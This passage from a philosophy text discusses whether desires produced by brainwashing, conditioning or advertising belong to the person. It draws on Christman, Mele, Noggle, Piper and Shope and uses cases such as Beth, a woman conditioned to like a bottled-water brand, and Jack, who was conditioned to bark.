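John Christman added history to the theory. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, describes his account as starting from Frankfurt's and Gerald Dworkin's theories and adding the process by which people acquire their beliefs and desires. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions that Christman proposed in 1991. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if

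- she did not resist its development when she paid attention to the process, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention,
- nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance, and
- her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Beth fails the test because she had already turned down the dean's ordinary attempts at persuasion and would surely have resisted the brainwashers if she had known about them. She might thank the dean after hearing his confession, but she would still fail, because the test concerns how she would have responded while her values were changing.

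The woman's case is less clear. Most people know what advertisements are for and watch them anyway. If she would not have minded the lakes had she noticed them, the liking is hers by Christman's test, even though an advertiser produced it deliberately. If she would have looked away, the liking is not hers, even if she has since come to enjoy it. The experiments in which people tried to resist the effect of pairings add a third possibility. Someone who noticed the lakes and tried but failed to stop them from affecting her would have actually resisted the liking, so it would not be hers.

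Of the three accounts of ownership, this one gives disclosure the largest role, because it depends on how people respond to learning about the process. But a debriefing comes too late to be a direct test. The woman learns about the process after she has come to like the water, and liking it may make her more forgiving of the process.

Christman (1993) admitted two remaining problems with his test in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, a reply to Mele. What a person would have done can depend on irrelevant accidents, so the woman might have resisted the advertisement on a bad day but not on a good one. People can also judge a desire and its origins differently. Christman wrote that he might love being able to play the piano but hate the techniques his old teacher used on him. If he would have resisted those techniques as a child, the test seems to imply that his love of playing is not his own.

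In later work, Christman asked instead whether a person feels alienated from a desire when she reflects on how she acquired it. This test handles the piano case better, because an adult can resent the lessons without feeling alienated from his love of music. But it brings back the problem of Beth, who may not feel alienated after the brainwashing, so Christman still needs some way to rule out reflection distorted by the process that produced the desire.

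Consenting to a process doesn't guarantee that the resulting desire is the person's own either. In Noggle (1995), *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire*, Hansel is too easily distracted at work and has himself conditioned to want to concentrate. His new desire seems to be his own, though it came from conditioning. Gretel also consents to conditioning, but only because a psychologist has already conditioned her to want more sessions. She doesn't resist the later sessions, yet few people would say that the desires they produce are hers. Christman could reply that the first session interfered with her reflection, but she might reflect clearly and still give weight to a desire that the psychologist conditioned in her.

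### Values that somebody erased

Mele thinks that some histories count against a person however wholeheartedly she endorses the result. His most precise statement of this concerns responsibility for actions. In Mele (2025), *Moral Responsibility*, he repeats a set of conditions that together rule it out:

- For years, the person's values kept her from even wanting to do this kind of thing.
- She was responsible for having those values.
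- Recent manipulation, to which she did not consent, suddenly and radically changed them.
- Any ability she still has to act otherwise comes only from her new values, or those values leave her unable to bring herself to do so.

Mele describes a woman who worked hard to become kind but wakes up one morning with the values of a ruthless killer, because manipulators have replaced her own. She meets all of these conditions, yet Mele expects most readers to feel that she is not responsible for what she does that morning. A confession from the manipulators would not by itself change this verdict, because she would judge the news by her new values.

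Suzie Instant is the natural counterexample, since she too has values that somebody gave her. Mele replies that his conditions don't apply to her because she had no earlier values to erase. He can therefore leave open whether she is responsible, or even whether such a being is possible, and still say that the kind woman isn't responsible. This answers McKenna's argument from Suzie to Beth by identifying a difference between them that does not seem arbitrary.

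Young children are a harder case for Mele. McKenna points out that a child's first values are a matter of luck, and he doubts that it matters how the child got them. Mele imagines a nice little boy, Mickey, whom manipulators give a rascal's values overnight. Mickey was never responsible for his old values, so he doesn't meet Mele's conditions, but Mele is still inclined to excuse him for being unkind the next morning. Mele points out that Mickey had learned a little from the consequences of his behavior and would hardly have been unkind without the manipulators. If Mele is right about Mickey, his four conditions don't cover every history that matters.

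Mele's theory doesn't cover the bottled water case either, because the advertiser did not overturn the woman's values and she can easily buy something else. It therefore doesn't settle whether most of the likings that psychologists have produced in experiments are the person's own. McKenna likewise restricts his discussion to people whom somebody has changed on a large scale, leaving out those who have acquired a single belief or desire. Mele also describes an imaginary woman, Athena, who comes into existence fully formed but can shed any of her values, and he thinks she could hold those values autonomously. This suggests that if the woman in the bottled water case could easily get rid of her liking, for example by pairing the logo with unpleasant pictures, and chose to keep it, that would count in favor of its being hers.

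### From survival to ownership

The woman still likes the water after learning what the advertiser did. This shows that the liking is her own only if a liking that was not her own would have gone away when she learned where it came from.

The experiments on persistence make that premise hard to believe, because participants did not need to endorse an attitude to keep it. After learning that the basis for their attitude was false, participants in the firefighter study kept part of a belief, and the students who learned Chinese characters kept part of a preference.

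Survival could still be weak evidence of endorsement. Suppose that people would endorse half of their implanted likings if they thought them over, that 95% of those survive disclosure, and that 60% of the others do too. (The numbers are only for illustration.) The probability that she would endorse a liking that has survived is then

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.95}{0.5\times 0.95+0.5\times 0.60}=\frac{0.475}{0.775}\approx 61\%$$

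Because the liking survived disclosure, the probability that she would endorse it rises, but only from 50% to 61%. If the liking had disappeared, the probability would have fallen to 11%, so losing a liking is much stronger evidence than keeping one. Even that evidence can mislead, because some people give up things they chose freely when they are annoyed at having been part of a manipulation.

In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of her book, Piper reads Brandt's test in two ways. A desire might qualify as rational because it survives, for whatever reason, or it might survive because the person recognizes that it is rational. Survival is evidence of the person's judgment only on the second reading. If someone's liking persists because she has seen the logo a thousand times, it survives for a reason unrelated to what she thinks of it.

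Noggle's account suggests that a desire's survival after disclosure can even count against its being the person's own. His main example is Jack, whom a kidnapper conditioned to feel an urge to bark like a dog whenever he sees somebody in a necktie. Jack doesn't believe anything that would make barking sensible. Noggle proposes that the conditioning left him with a *quasi-belief*, a mental state that produces desires as a belief would, but that he can't find by introspection or correct with evidence. An ordinary desire changes when the belief behind it does. Someone who wants to drink from a glass because they think it holds a chocolate shake will stop wanting to when they learn it holds motor oil. Jack could learn everything about neckties and still want to bark. On this account, one sign that a desire is alien is that it persists when the person has none of the beliefs that would make sense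 of it.

This can't be the whole test, because many ordinary tastes don't depend on beliefs either. Someone who likes sweet things will still like them whatever she learns about sugar. Noggle also leaves aside the kind of conditioning in which a dog salivates at a bell, and evaluative conditioning is more like that than like what happened to Jack. But his account shows why a persistent liking may come from a part of the mind that disclosure doesn't affect, in which case its survival is weak evidence of the person's considered view.

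Noggle thinks satisfying an alien desire benefits a person only by relieving frustration. If a drug took away Jack's distress, barking would have no further value for him. The woman's case seems different, because she may enjoy the water she drinks, and that enjoyment is worth having even if an advertiser caused it. She can have a good reason to keep buying the brand without settling whether the liking is her own.

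### Good reasons for a liking with a bad origin

Rejecting every liking that began with manipulation would also be a mistake. Shope (1978), in *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires*, compared desires with beliefs. A belief that starts as a prejudice can later turn out to have good evidence behind it, and it is then rational despite its origin. Shope complained that the articles that preceded Brandt's book ignored the same possibility for desires. He thought that what actually influences a desire matters more than what would happen to it under ideal conditions.

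A reader might love a sponsored thriller that a chatbot steered her to. If she buys the sequel because she enjoyed the first book, she has a reason that the sponsor did not give her, and it would be odd to call that preference the sponsor's. Mele agrees that implanted values don't always excuse people. In one of his examples, Phil has long believed on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons secretly change that belief overnight, and the next morning he helps build a house for charity, as he often does. Few readers would deny him credit for it, because he acted on generosity he already had.

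Such reasons are hard to tell from excuses, since the firefighter participants also thought they had reasons of their own. A person who isn't sure can look for a test that the manipulation could not have affected. If the woman tries several waters from unmarked glasses and prefers the one she already buys, she has some support for her preference that doesn't depend on the logo. If she can't tell them apart, taste was not a reason for her preference, although she may still like the bottle.

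Beth can't easily do anything similar. If she compares a weekend of philosophy with a weekend among friends, she will prefer the philosophy, and she will be judging by values the brainwashers gave her. Her old reasons might survive in letters or in the memories of people who knew her. She could understand them, but whether they would move her depends on how much of the earlier Beth the brainwashers left.
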